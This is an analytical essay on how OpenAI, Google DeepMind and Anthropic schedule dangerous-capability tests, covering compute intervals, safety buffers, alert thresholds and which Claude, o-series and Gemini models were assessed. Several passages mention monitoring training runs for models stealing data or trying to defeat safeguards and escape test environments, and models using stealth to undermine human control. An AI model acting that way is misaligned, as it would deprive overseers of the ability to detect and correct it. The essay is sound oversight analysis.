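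OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the main rule of version 2, that models go through a suite of automated tests before deployment. Assessments "may" also take place during development and after release. For models covered by the European law, OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for example because further post-training has materially changed its capabilities.

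There is also a limit in months. Once every six months, OpenAI will decide whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary in any of these cases:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code of practice

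This is the first fixed interval since the beta that affects how current OpenAI's knowledge of a model must be, but it is an interval between decisions, and OpenAI can decide that capabilities have not changed without running a new assessment. The second exception could also leave a report out of date for longer than it seems to allow. Suppose OpenAI updates a report in January and skips the July update because it plans to release a better model in August. If that release is delayed until the winter, the next scheduled decision is the following January, when the report is a year old. OpenAI has not said what happens when a planned release is late, although new grounds for concern would still require an update.

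Between full assessments, OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run "lighter-touch" tests, for example when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed. This wording does not commit it to running any. A compute trigger could have prompted a similar quick check to decide whether more work was needed.

The new document includes something like a safety buffer. OpenAI promises to apply "appropriate safety margins" and reports that it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This is a cautious way to handle an unclear result, but it can't help with a model that OpenAI has not yet tested.

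### From release dates to training runs

In version 2, OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year and expected to update it again before any of its models reached a Critical level. It had not updated the framework by 1 September 2026, when it designated Astra as its first Critical model, for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 framework as the one the company had applied. OpenAI had not promised an update, and it could have reviewed the framework without issuing a new version. But its rules on when to test a model in training still dated from when it believed that even its most advanced models could not pose severe risks.

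In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed a broader approach, one that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It had begun to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools for its more capable models. Automated systems look for behavior such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. It estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as running the monitored models.

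Monitoring is continuous, so in one sense it goes further than a test at every doubling. It can show that a model is trying to break out of its test environment, but a model's good behavior doesn't show how much it could help an attacker who asked. To measure that, OpenAI still has to run a capability test and decide when to run it.

OpenAI then proposed a new trigger. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI was working on a framework to formalize this practice, but the publications listed on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no new version of the Preparedness Framework.

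A rule like this would close much of the gap that version 2 opened, because it applies during training and to reinforcement learning, where the old twofold interval was weakest. It would also require OpenAI to make its case before continuing a run. Its effect would depend on how often a run has to stop for new documentation. If one safety case covers a whole run, a model can still grow many times over before anyone has to reassess it, so OpenAI would need to set an interval for assessments within the run.

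OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on a series of thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before they go further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It would judge when a model has reached a threshold partly by the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. A model with a perplexity of three is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between three equally likely options.

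Anthropic had suggested the same underlying measure in 2023 for estimating effective compute, and it still captures little of the gains made after pretraining. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests, which could cover some of those gains. The thresholds would be fixed points on a common scale, so a developer could not postpone a check by choosing a convenient starting point. OpenAI has not yet proposed where to set the first threshold.

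## Google DeepMind from 2024 to 2026: the sixfold interval and what replaced it

Google DeepMind chose the longest interval of the three companies, a sixfold increase in effective compute, and kept it for less than nine months. It set the interval in version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. In version 2.0, from February 2025, it promised only to test "regularly". Since September 2025, its main trigger for an assessment has been the release of a new model, as at OpenAI.

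### The sixfold step

Google DeepMind wrote in version 1.0 that it was "aiming" to test its models "every 6x in effective compute and for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress". A footnote defined effective compute as a measure of a model's performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into one figure. Scaling laws are curves like the one Anthropic had suggested for test loss. Google DeepMind did not specify which curve it would use or the starting point for measuring the increase. It also did not mention tests during training, although "our models" could include unfinished or unreleased ones.

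The 100-day example run ends at 16 times the effective compute of the last model assessed. The model reaches the sixfold mark halfway through day 38, and training ends before the next step, at 36 times. The compute condition therefore requires only one test, more than 60 days before the end of training. The finished model has about 2.7 times the effective compute of the tested checkpoint, and only the fine-tuning condition could require another test.

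Outside large runs, a sixfold step takes almost nine months at the nearly twelvefold yearly growth that Anthropic's 2024 figures imply. But a compute trigger has the advantage over a calendar that it comes sooner when progress speeds up. One of the capability thresholds in version 1.0 was a model that could triple the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading laboratory. If algorithms normally improve 2.8-fold a year, tripling the pace would raise that to about 22-fold (2.8³). With compute still growing 4.2-fold a year, effective compute would then grow sixfold in under five months.

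### From effective compute to model size

To give readers a sense of scale, Google DeepMind added a rough estimate that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. It did not show the calculation, but the upper figure is easy to reconstruct. The size of a model is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Each piece of training text takes an amount of calculation roughly proportional to that number, so

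training compute ∝ model size × amount of data

If a developer increases training data in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size. A sixfold increase in compute then allows a model about 2.45 (√6) times as large.

A developer could reach the lower figure in at least two ways. It could double the model's size and train it on three times as much data, which takes six times the compute. Or it could double both the size and the data, which takes four times the compute, and get the remaining factor of 1.5 from better training methods.

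Google DeepMind warned that effective compute and model size have no direct relationship. If a new method makes training six times as efficient, a developer can increase effective compute sixfold without making the model larger. Converting model size to compute is more useful for large jumps. A model ten times as large as the old one, trained on ten times as much data, needs 100 times the compute. A developer that kept to the sixfold interval would test it at 6 and 36 times the old model's compute, and the finished model would have 2.8 times the compute it had at the second test.

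### Three months of "fine-tuning progress"

Google DeepMind's second condition resembles Anthropic's three-month limit from 2023, but it counts months of "fine-tuning progress", which could mean at least three things.

The simplest reading is three calendar months, in which case "progress" only explains what the test is meant to detect. The phrase could also refer to the time Google DeepMind spends fine-tuning a particular model, in which case a model that the company had released and left alone would never become due for another test. Or it could mean the amount of improvement that fine-tuning usually delivers in three months, so the interval would shrink as research sped up. In 2024, Anthropic informally guessed that post-training enhancements triple effective compute each year, which multiplies it by about 1.3 in three months. If the rate rose to tenfold a year, models would make the same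 progress in about six weeks.

The third reading fits the words best and would give the most protection in a period of fast progress, but Google DeepMind would need a way to measure progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic wrote five months later that it had no such metric, so it used calendar time.

In *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, Stein-Perlman (2024) complained that the framework did not provide for tests after a model's release, when better prompting and scaffolding (agent software) can make it more capable. A senior Google DeepMind employee replied in the comments that the phrase was "just poor wording" and was meant to cover these gains too. That rules out the second reading, since a released model had to be tested even if nobody was fine-tuning it. The employee did not say whether the three months were calendar months, and the company later dropped the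 clause without correcting the phrase.

### A buffer the same size as the interval

Google DeepMind planned to cover the gaps between rounds with "early warning evaluations". A model that passed a set of these tests might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round. In another footnote, Google DeepMind said it had to be confident that a model would pass before the model was "6x in effective compute or 3 months of fine-tuning away" from that level.

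The buffer was therefore the same size as the interval. If a model reaches the threshold at effective compute *T*, the latest acceptable point for the alarm is *T*/6. A model that Google DeepMind tests just below that point does not set off the alarm, and its next test is due after sixfold growth:

6 × *T*/6 = *T*

The model reaches the threshold just as the next test begins. Anthropic's 2023 policy had the same sixfold buffer but a fourfold interval, so a model could grow another 1.5-fold between the next test and the threshold.

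In the 100-day run, if the last model assessed was just below the alarm level, the new one reaches the threshold after 37.5 days, just as its assessment is due. If the assessment takes 30 days and training continues, the model is at 1.8*T* when the results are ready. Google DeepMind would have had to stop the run for a month or set the alarm at about *T*/11 to finish the assessment before the model crossed the threshold.

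This is the worst case, since a test can fall anywhere between the alarm point and the threshold. If every position is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the model can still grow at least 2.4-fold before reaching the threshold in half of all cases, and less than Anthropic's minimum of 1.5-fold in about 23 percent. But when the testing interval equals the buffer, exactly one test due under the compute condition falls inside the buffer. If that test wrongly shows that the model is harmless, the model will have crossed the threshold by the next one, unless the fine-tuning condition has brought a test forward.

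Under the footnote, the alarm has to allow for sixfold growth in effective compute "or" three months of fine-tuning, but a model can gain from both between two tests. If a model just below the alarm grows almost sixfold through pretraining and gains almost three months' worth of fine-tuning, which at Anthropic's guessed rate is another factor of 1.3, it reaches about 1.3*T* without meeting either condition for a test. To allow for both kinds of growth, the buffer would have to be nearly eightfold.

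Two details in version 1.0 reduce this problem. First, the sixfold buffer was a minimum, since Google DeepMind wanted models to pass the tests before they were that close to the threshold. With the alarm at *T*/8, the next test would come at 0.75*T*. Second, Google DeepMind counted anything that "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding could add as part of a model's capabilities. The test result would therefore already include any improvements that testers foresaw correctly, and only unforeseen ones could use up the buffer and carry the model past the threshold.

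All of this depends on tests that can show when a model is a factor of six away from danger. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described some of Google DeepMind's research on this. The company's Frontier Safety Team had worked on methods for estimating how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, and had collected predictions about future capabilities from expert forecasters. Such methods are more useful for setting an alarm than a pass or fail result, because two models that both fail a task may be at very different distances from success. But Dragan and colleagues presented them as mechanisms that could form a "future" early warning system. Version 1.0 of the framework included no pass conditions, and Stein-Perlman noted that it did not explain how the company would recognise the warning signs for its seven thresholds.

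Google DeepMind wrote that it would pause further development or deployment if a model set off the alarm before the right safeguards were ready, or take other measures such as designing more precise tests. More precise tests make sense when the first alarm is deliberately early, because the model may still be far from the threshold, but they are a poor substitute for a pause when the model has already reached the threshold by the time it is tested.

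### Was the sixfold interval ever in force?

Google DeepMind described version 1.0 as a pilot and aimed to implement it by early 2025, which it expected to be well before the risks materialised. Stein-Perlman noted that the document often uses the word "aim" but never "commit", and concluded that it contained no commitments and that the company should not get much credit for it. Stein-Perlman found the details of the testing plan reasonable and thought Google DeepMind could have committed to regular tests. Stein-Perlman considered the rest of the framework too vague to commit to, because it did not connect particular test results to particular safeguards.

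The Google DeepMind employee replied that the company preferred to try out the framework for a while and fix any problems, because the science was at an early stage, and added that it was already testing for dangerous capabilities without a formal commitment. Another commenter took the caution as a good sign, because it suggested that Google's leaders thought carefully about which promises to make.

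This has some merit, because a company that tries out an interval first can find out whether it is practical and avoid having to report lapses like Anthropic's three-day delay. But a trial is most useful to others if the company reports the results, and Google DeepMind has not explained what it learned about the sixfold interval.

Google DeepMind said in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) that it had implemented the framework in its processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. The same announcement introduced version 2.0, which no longer contained the sixfold interval. Google DeepMind had therefore used some form of version 1.0 before replacing it, but it did not say whether it had measured effective compute or scheduled a test because of a sixfold increase.

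The sixfold interval probably had little effect, because version 1.0 was current for only 263 days. At growth of nearly twelvefold a year, effective compute takes about 265 days to increase sixfold, so a developer that tested a model on the day of publication would not quite have been due to test again when version 2.0 came out. A single large training run could have produced a sixfold increase much sooner, and two three-month periods would have passed. The sixfold interval was at most a working aim during a pilot, and Google DeepMind withdrew it at about the time it had meant to have the framework fully in place.

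### Version 2.0: "regularly"

In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that it intended to evaluate its "most powerful frontier models regularly". It also intended to test any of these models that might show an "exceptional increase" in capabilities over earlier ones. Where appropriate, it would assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training.

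Version 2.0 is clearer about training, which version 1.0 did not mention in connection with tests, but it is weaker in other respects. It narrows the promise from "our models" to the most powerful ones, and it removes both numbers and the footnotes on effective compute, model size and the buffer.

Google DeepMind kept the early warning evaluations but gave the pass condition a clearer name, "alert threshold". The threshold was still meant to show when a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests. The company wrote that it might test more often or adjust the threshold if the rate of progress suggested that "our safety buffer is no longer adequate".

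This is sensible, but without an interval, nobody outside the company can work out how wide the buffer should be. At growth of nearly twelvefold a year, a company that tests every six months needs an alert threshold of about *T*/3.4, while one that tests once a year needs about *T*/12, though both could claim to test regularly. Google DeepMind may have set an internal schedule, and its testers would need some idea of one to choose an alert threshold, but version 2.0 does not include it.

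Google DeepMind also weakened what it promised to do after an alarm. In version 1.0, it said it "would" pause or take other measures if the necessary safeguards were not ready, but in version 2.0 it said only that its response plan "may" involve a pause.

Google DeepMind gave no reason for dropping the sixfold interval. Its announcement listed three key updates, on security levels, safeguards for released models and the risk that a model might deliberately undermine human control. None of them concerned the timing of tests. In footnotes to version 2.0, the company did explain why it had removed autonomy as a separate area of risk and replaced its graded levels of deployment safeguards with a single process.

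Google DeepMind did write in version 2.0 that certain safeguards are worth much less to society if other developers do not adopt them, and that its own adoption of the framework might depend on what the rest of the field did. This argument is reasonable for expensive protection against model theft, since a thief can go to the least secure developer. It is much less persuasive for a testing interval, because a company learns what its own model can do whether or not its competitors test theirs.

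### Version 3.0: a new model, or a material change

Google DeepMind replaced "regularly" with specific triggers in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 22 September 2025. It conducts a risk assessment for a new frontier model's "first external deployment", meaning its first release outside Google. It also assesses later versions of the model if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". These assessments continue until Google retires the model or deploys a more capable one.

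The rule was firmer than before in one respect, because Google DeepMind now wrote that it does test, rather than that it was "aiming" or "intending" to. Outsiders can see when a new model is released and then look for evidence of an assessment. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, for example, Google DeepMind states that it carried out a structured risk assessment in line with version 3.0.

Google DeepMind runs general capability tests, including automated benchmarks, to decide whether a later version needs an assessment. The tests cover areas such as coding, reasoning and multilingual ability, and the company may run them after a pretraining or post-training run. They serve the same purpose as Anthropic's preliminary check of 2024, but without a figure like Anthropic's factor of four. Version 3.0 does not specify how large an increase must be to count as "material" or which earlier version the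 company compares the new one with.

Google DeepMind's reason for this trigger was that a material change in capability may change a model's risks or undermine the argument for accepting them. This is a good reason to reassess a model when its capabilities change, but it doesn't explain why the company dropped the maximum interval. A sixfold increase in effective compute would almost certainly be a material change, so Google DeepMind could have kept the number as an example.

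The public explanation was no more specific about timing. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the company had drawn on lessons from implementing earlier versions and now described its risk assessment in more detail, but they did not identify any lesson about how often to test.

Google's rule is to stop reassessing a model once it deploys a more capable one. This saves work, since an older model will rarely be the most dangerous one available. But the newer model may have stronger safeguards. If the older one remains available with weaker safeguards and someone finds a much better way to use it, it could be easier to misuse than the newer one.

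There is a larger gap for models used inside Google. Since version 3.0, the company must review a safety case before using a model internally on a large scale, if the model has reached one of the thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research. But the only assessment required for every new frontier model is tied to external release. If Google first uses a model internally for months, it has to notice by other means that the model has reached a threshold. Google DeepMind can partly do this, because it may judge these thresholds by how much its own research is speeding up as well as by tests. However, that evidence appears only after staff have started using the model, which is late for a review meant to happen before large-scale use.

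In version 3.0, the alert threshold was still meant to give warning before the next assessment, and Google DeepMind repeated its promise to reconsider the buffer if progress was too fast. But the gap between assessments can vary a great deal when their timing depends on releases and material changes. The company would have to set the threshold for the largest jump it expected between two assessments rather than a typical one.

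### Version 3.1: a second condition

The current text is version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. The company now calls its full round of tests and analysis a "critical capability assessment" and runs one before the first external release of a new frontier model. It calls the preliminary check a "material capability change assessment".

For later versions of a model, there are two conditions for a full assessment, and both have to apply:

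- The new version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.
- Google DeepMind believes that the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks.

Version 3.0 required only the first condition, and the second was the reason for it. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind narrowed the trigger by requiring both. Suppose that a new version of Gemini is much better at programming. Under version 3.0, this called for a new risk assessment, although the company could reuse still-valid parts of the old one. Under version 3.1, staff can decide that the previous Gemini model was so far from the threshold for cyberattacks that the improvement doesn't matter.

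That will often be the right decision, and it saves experts from repeating work. But staff have to make it before the full assessment, which is supposed to measure how far the model is from the threshold. The glossary's example of an increase that would require an assessment is a model "reaching a CCL that the previous version of the model had not reached", but the company would need the assessment to be sure whether this had happened. Google DeepMind partly addresses this by saying that it "may" run lightweight versions of its early warning evaluations as part of the check. The second condition would be much safer if it ran them every time.

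Version 3.1 improves on its predecessor by specifying the starting point for comparison. Like Anthropic from 2024 to 2026, Google DeepMind compares each new version of a model with the last checkpoint that had a critical capability assessment, so small upgrades are counted cumulatively.

Google DeepMind runs the check on various checkpoints when it completes a post-training run. This timing suits a period in which much of the progress comes from reinforcement learning, and it is easier to apply than "3 months of fine-tuning progress" because staff know when a run has ended. The check uses a model's size, origin and performance on general benchmarks, so size still has a small effect on when Google DeepMind assesses its models, though the company gives no figure for it.

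The employee said in 2024 that the three-month condition covered improvements that require no further training, namely better prompting and scaffolding for a model already in use. Under version 3.1, a better agent program triggers a check only if it comes with a new post-training run or a new version of the model. Google DeepMind tries to include suitable scaffolding in its tests and monitors models after release, but it sets no deadline for assessing them again.

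Version 3.1 also sets no interval for tests within a large training run. The company manages risk "as appropriate" throughout development, and the definite checks come after post-training and before release. In the 100-day run, the model could reach sixteen times its predecessor's effective compute without a required test, whereas under version 1.0 the company would have aimed to test it on day 38.

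A footnote exempts low-risk external releases, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers. Google DeepMind can skip the assessment only if it decides that the release would be acceptable even if the model had reached a dangerous threshold. For a Critical Capability Level, that includes having a safety case.

### How far ahead the alarm is now

Google DeepMind says in the glossary to version 3.1 that it sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than its Critical Capability Levels. The alert thresholds are meant to allow for the possibility that a model reaches a level before the next "critical capability assessment cycle". In 2024 the company wanted the alert to come at or before one sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the level.

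A small margin works only if the next assessment comes soon. If "marginally" meant that a model's effective compute could grow by 20 percent before the model reached the threshold, a developer whose effective compute grew nearly twelvefold a year would use up the margin in 27 days. Google DeepMind may instead mean a small difference in ability, which can correspond to a large difference in compute, as a small difference in test loss does. Without a unit, "marginally" could describe a buffer of almost any size.

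The alert threshold also no longer has to be a test score, and may draw on expert judgement and other information. This lets the company consider signs that a test would miss, but makes it harder to show afterwards that a model crossed the threshold.

Google DeepMind can also update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, "to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate", if it decides that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level. Anthropic had a similar procedure in 2023, but it defined a false alarm as one with a more than sixfold buffer. Google DeepMind has no such figure, and a model that is still far from a Critical Capability Level should seldom reach an alert threshold set only slightly below it.

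The new Tracked Capability Levels in version 3.1 provide some earlier protection. They apply to capabilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind has defined one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and another for a model's stealth and awareness of its own situation, which together might allow it to undermine human control. When a model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness, Google DeepMind will carry out "periodic" assessments of the remaining risk from misalignment, including the risk from internal use, but it does not state how often.

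These levels could serve as a warning that a more dangerous capability is coming, as OpenAI's "medium" level once did. They do not replace the old buffer, because Google DeepMind does not estimate how much a model can improve between a tracked level and a critical one. It also sets alert thresholds only for the critical levels, so a model can reach a tracked level without first triggering an alert.

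### Outside views of the current rules

In the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member judges the new version a meaningful improvement. The writer likes the earlier thresholds and finds the risk management process easier to understand, including when and how Google reassesses new versions of its models. The writer also welcomes that Google DeepMind kept its legal obligations in the same document as its other safety rules, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had written separate documents.

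Its main criticism is that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. The governance section does not say who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. The writer does not object to the lack of a fixed interval, but the criticism applies strongly to the timing of assessments, because readers cannot tell who at Google decides whether an increase is material and whether it undermines the case for accepting the risks.

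The same post suggests that Google could publish something like Anthropic's Risk Reports. If Google also adopted Anthropic's schedule, it would again have a deadline measured in months, though for publishing a report and not necessarily for running new tests.

In *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, an article for the trade publication PPC Land, Rijo (2026) counts six changes in version 3.1 and classes three of them as editorial, including the added detail on risk management. That detail matters more for the timing of assessments than anything else in the change log, because it includes the second condition for reassessing a model. Google DeepMind does not mention in the log that the trigger has become narrower.

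Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, applied that version's critical and tracked levels to Gemini 4 Argon. The framework sets one fixed period, which applies to the document and not to the models. Google DeepMind promised in version 3.0 to update the framework at least once a year, and in version 3.1 to review it at least once a year. It could therefore complete the next review, due by April 2027, without changing the rules on testing.

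## Which models the clauses caused to be assessed

In its own documents, Anthropic used its interval clause mainly to explain why a model did not need a full assessment. It did this in the model cards and system cards for four releases between June 2024 and September 2025, though it still ran tests each time. It fully assessed Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the first two Claude 4 models, but it explained the 2025 assessments by citing the upcoming release of a frontier model, not a fourfold increase or a time limit. OpenAI reported testing models during training but did not link the tests to a doubling of effective compute.

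| Model | Released | What the developer wrote about timing | Tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Tests promised in its policy | Full protocol | ASL-2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Below the fourfold step | Narrower tests | ASL-2 |
| o1-preview, o1-mini | September 2024 | Tests throughout training | Four risk categories | Medium risk |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | Full protocol not triggered | "Comprehensive" tests | ASL-2 |
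| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Release of a frontier model | Full assessment | ASL-2 |
| o3, o4-mini | April 2025 | First release under version 2 | Three risk categories | Below High |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Release of a frontier model | Full assessment | ASL-3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Release of a frontier model | Full assessment | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Neither condition met | Automated tests only | ASL-3 |
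| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Not "notably more capable" | Mainly automated tests | ASL-3 |

### Claude 3 Opus

Claude 3 Opus is the strongest candidate for a model that Anthropic assessed because of the compute step. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* describes the tests for catastrophic risk as a commitment under the company's policy. Two months later, Anthropic explained that it was applying both of the policy's triggers. Claude 3 Opus had presumably reached the step, but Anthropic did not give the measured increase then. The three-month limit could have led to a test at about the same time.

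The assessment also gave a good reason for a time limit. Anthropic's teams informally estimated what three more months of work on prompting, tools and similar techniques might add without further pretraining. They gave a 30 percent chance that the model would then reach the warning line for autonomy, 30 percent for at least one line on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5 percent for cyberattack. Some of the forecasters had in mind the next round's tests, which did not exist yet, so the figures are rough. Even if these chances overlapped completely, the model had about a 30 percent chance of reaching a warning line within three months, and a trigger based on pretraining would not have required a test to detect it.

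### The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* acknowledged that the model was more capable than Claude 3 Opus but said that it "does not trigger the 4x effective compute threshold" for the full protocol. It did not say how large the increase in effective compute was, so readers could not tell whether the model had narrowly missed the threshold.

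The improvement was large on at least one relevant test. When Anthropic tested models on fixing a bug or adding a feature in an open-source codebase, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64 percent of the problems and Claude 3 Opus solved 38 percent. Anthropic used a similar test to look for autonomous capabilities. A model could therefore solve about two-thirds more problems of a kind that mattered for safety without the compute step requiring a full assessment.

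One explanation is that a factor of four was too large. Another is that Anthropic's measure of effective compute missed gains made after pretraining. Anthropic described the gains in risk-related areas as consistent with "incremental training and elicitation techniques", which somewhat supports the second explanation. One coding test isn't enough to settle the question, but such a large jump was a good reason to check whether the trigger still worked.

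Anthropic did test the model for dangerous capabilities. It ran automated tests of the model's knowledge of weapons and measured how much the model helped non-experts with related tasks. It tested cyberattack skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system. The UK's AI Safety Institute tested a near-final version, and METR did an initial exploration of the model's autonomy.

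Anthropic set scores in advance that would suggest the model was close to needing stronger safeguards. If the model exceeded one, a council of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the heads of testing and outside experts would decide whether to test further or add protections. The model stayed below these scores. Anthropic had to estimate how a version without safety training would perform, and warned that one of these estimates might be too low because safety training can make a model hedge its answers.

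Anthropic gave two reasons for running tests that its policy did not require. It wanted to learn more about testing, including how often to test, and it had promised the White House, the G7 and the Seoul summit that it would run targeted tests before any major release. Those promises tied testing to release dates, so they covered a model that the compute step had not covered.

The tests may not have been optional. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy also required tests every three months, and Claude 3 Opus had come out on 4 March, 108 days earlier. Another round was already due unless Anthropic had completed one in the spring. It may have done so, since it tracked the deadline closely enough to admit finishing a round three days late. But the addendum mentions only the compute step.

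The same problem is more serious for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic announced with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 22 October. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* refers to version 2.0 of the policy, then a week old, and states that neither model triggered the full protocol. The six-month limit in version 2.0 ran from the last full assessment. If that was the assessment of Claude 3 Opus, more than seven months had passed.

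This could be consistent with the policy if Anthropic counted a later round as a full assessment, or if it judged the models under version 1.0, which was in force while it prepared the release. But version 1.0 had the shorter limit, and four months had passed since the release of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not discuss the timing of its assessments in either addendum, so an outsider can't tell when the last qualifying round took place.

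Anthropic's models had also improved a great deal within the fourfold step by then. The upgraded Sonnet solved 78 percent of the problems on Anthropic's coding test, more than twice the share that Claude 3 Opus had solved. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of real software problems, the score had risen from 22.2 to 49 percent. If Anthropic compared the model with Claude 3 Opus, all of this progress counted as less than a fourfold increase.

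The upgraded Sonnet could also operate a computer by looking at screenshots and issuing commands. It completed 14.9 percent of a test of this skill, and 22 percent when Anthropic improved the prompt and let it take 50 steps instead of 15. A rule based on pretraining would miss both the new skill and the gain from the extra steps. Anthropic separately considered whether computer use created new risks and concluded that its existing tests were good enough for now.

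The exemption may have changed little in practice. Anthropic wrote that the full protocol had not been triggered, but in the same document it called its tests of the upgraded Sonnet "comprehensive safety evaluations". The tests included manual attempts to misuse the model, and the American and British safety institutes tested it jointly before release. Anthropic seems to have left out nothing except perhaps the formal report and decision that a full assessment required.

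### Full assessments in 2025

Anthropic fully assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released on 22 May. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* explains, in discussing the release decision, that the policy requires comprehensive evaluations "prior to releasing frontier models". Anthropic used the same words for the Claude 4 models.

The policy did not quite require this, since a new frontier model that had not grown enough could go without an assessment. Anthropic seems to have followed a simpler rule, under which every major new model got a full assessment but smaller upgrades might not. This rule resembles the one OpenAI adopted that April, and Anthropic was using it a year before dropping the interval.

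The six-month condition could not have required the Claude 4 assessment, because only 87 days separated the two releases. The Claude 4 models may have passed the fourfold step, or Anthropic may have assessed them because they were a new generation. Its account of the decision does not make clear which.

That assessment had the largest practical effect of any in the table. Anthropic had run a trial in which people tried to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with access to Claude Opus 4 scored an average of 63 percent, against 25 percent for those with only the internet. The ratio was 2.53, and Anthropic considered anything up to 2.8 acceptable. All participants still made critical errors, but outside experts found the model more worrying than earlier ones in parts of the process. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it put them in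 place as a precaution.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of about 2.1 in its own assessment, but the firm that graded the plans later revised its marking scheme, which lowered the figure to 1.53. Under the revised scheme, the ratio rose by a full point between two models released less than three months apart. If Anthropic had relied on the six-month condition alone, the next full assessment would not have been due until late August. The exact ratios are uncertain because the trials were small, with groups of eight to ten people for the Claude 4 models.

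Anthropic had anticipated this in February, when it wrote that there was "a substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, and it was already preparing them. Informal forecasts of this kind had replaced the safety buffer in 2024. This one was right, but it covered only the next model, and Anthropic made it when tests already showed clear signs of improvement.

In 2025, Anthropic also tested six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from different stages of training, from an early one with minimal fine-tuning to the final model. It called this "a new evaluation approach", which suggests that such testing had not been routine, although Anthropic had promised mid-training tests in 2023. The snapshots mainly followed the later stages of fine-tuning, so they don't show that Anthropic tested at set points during pretraining.

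These tests gave Anthropic more chances to catch a problem. Some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on cyberattack or autonomy tests, so the company used the highest score from any snapshot when it decided on safeguards. But even in its full assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic did not repeat the human trials on the final model. It instead checked that the final model's automated scores fell within the range of earlier snapshots.

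### Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic relied on its interval clause most explicitly in August 2025. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 sets out both conditions, states that the model met neither when compared with Claude Opus 4, and concludes that new tests under the policy "were therefore not required". Mowshowitz observed in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* that this made the whole round of testing optional.

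The exemption saved Anthropic a good deal of work. The company ran only automated tests and left out trials with human participants, sessions with expert testers and new tests by government partners. It also skipped one of its two sets of AI research tasks.

The decision to give Claude Opus 4.1 a lighter check was sensible, because the model already had ASL-3 safeguards and the results show little change from Claude Opus 4. It solved 18.4 of 42 hard software problems on average, compared with 16.6 for Claude Opus 4, and 18 of 35 cybersecurity challenges, compared with 16. It scored slightly better on one long virology task, slightly worse on another, and worse on several AI research tasks. Only 75 days had passed since the release of Claude Opus 4, so the time condition was far from being met.

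Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, is a harder case. Anthropic judged that it was not notably more capable, but also wrote that it had "substantial capability improvements" over earlier models and outperformed Claude Opus 4.1 on many tests. Anthropic did not publish the increase in effective compute, and when it announced this judgement it did not say which model it had used for comparison. Under the policy, it should have used the last model to have a comprehensive assessment, which appears to have been Claude Opus 4.

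Anthropic again concentrated on automated tests, but ran many more than it had for Opus 4.1. It tested snapshots from throughout training, including versions without safety training. Its biological tests covered virology, laboratory skills and ways to evade screening by companies that make DNA. They did not include the trials with novices or the expert sessions that had made Claude Opus 4 look more dangerous, so the exemption removed some of the most informative evidence.

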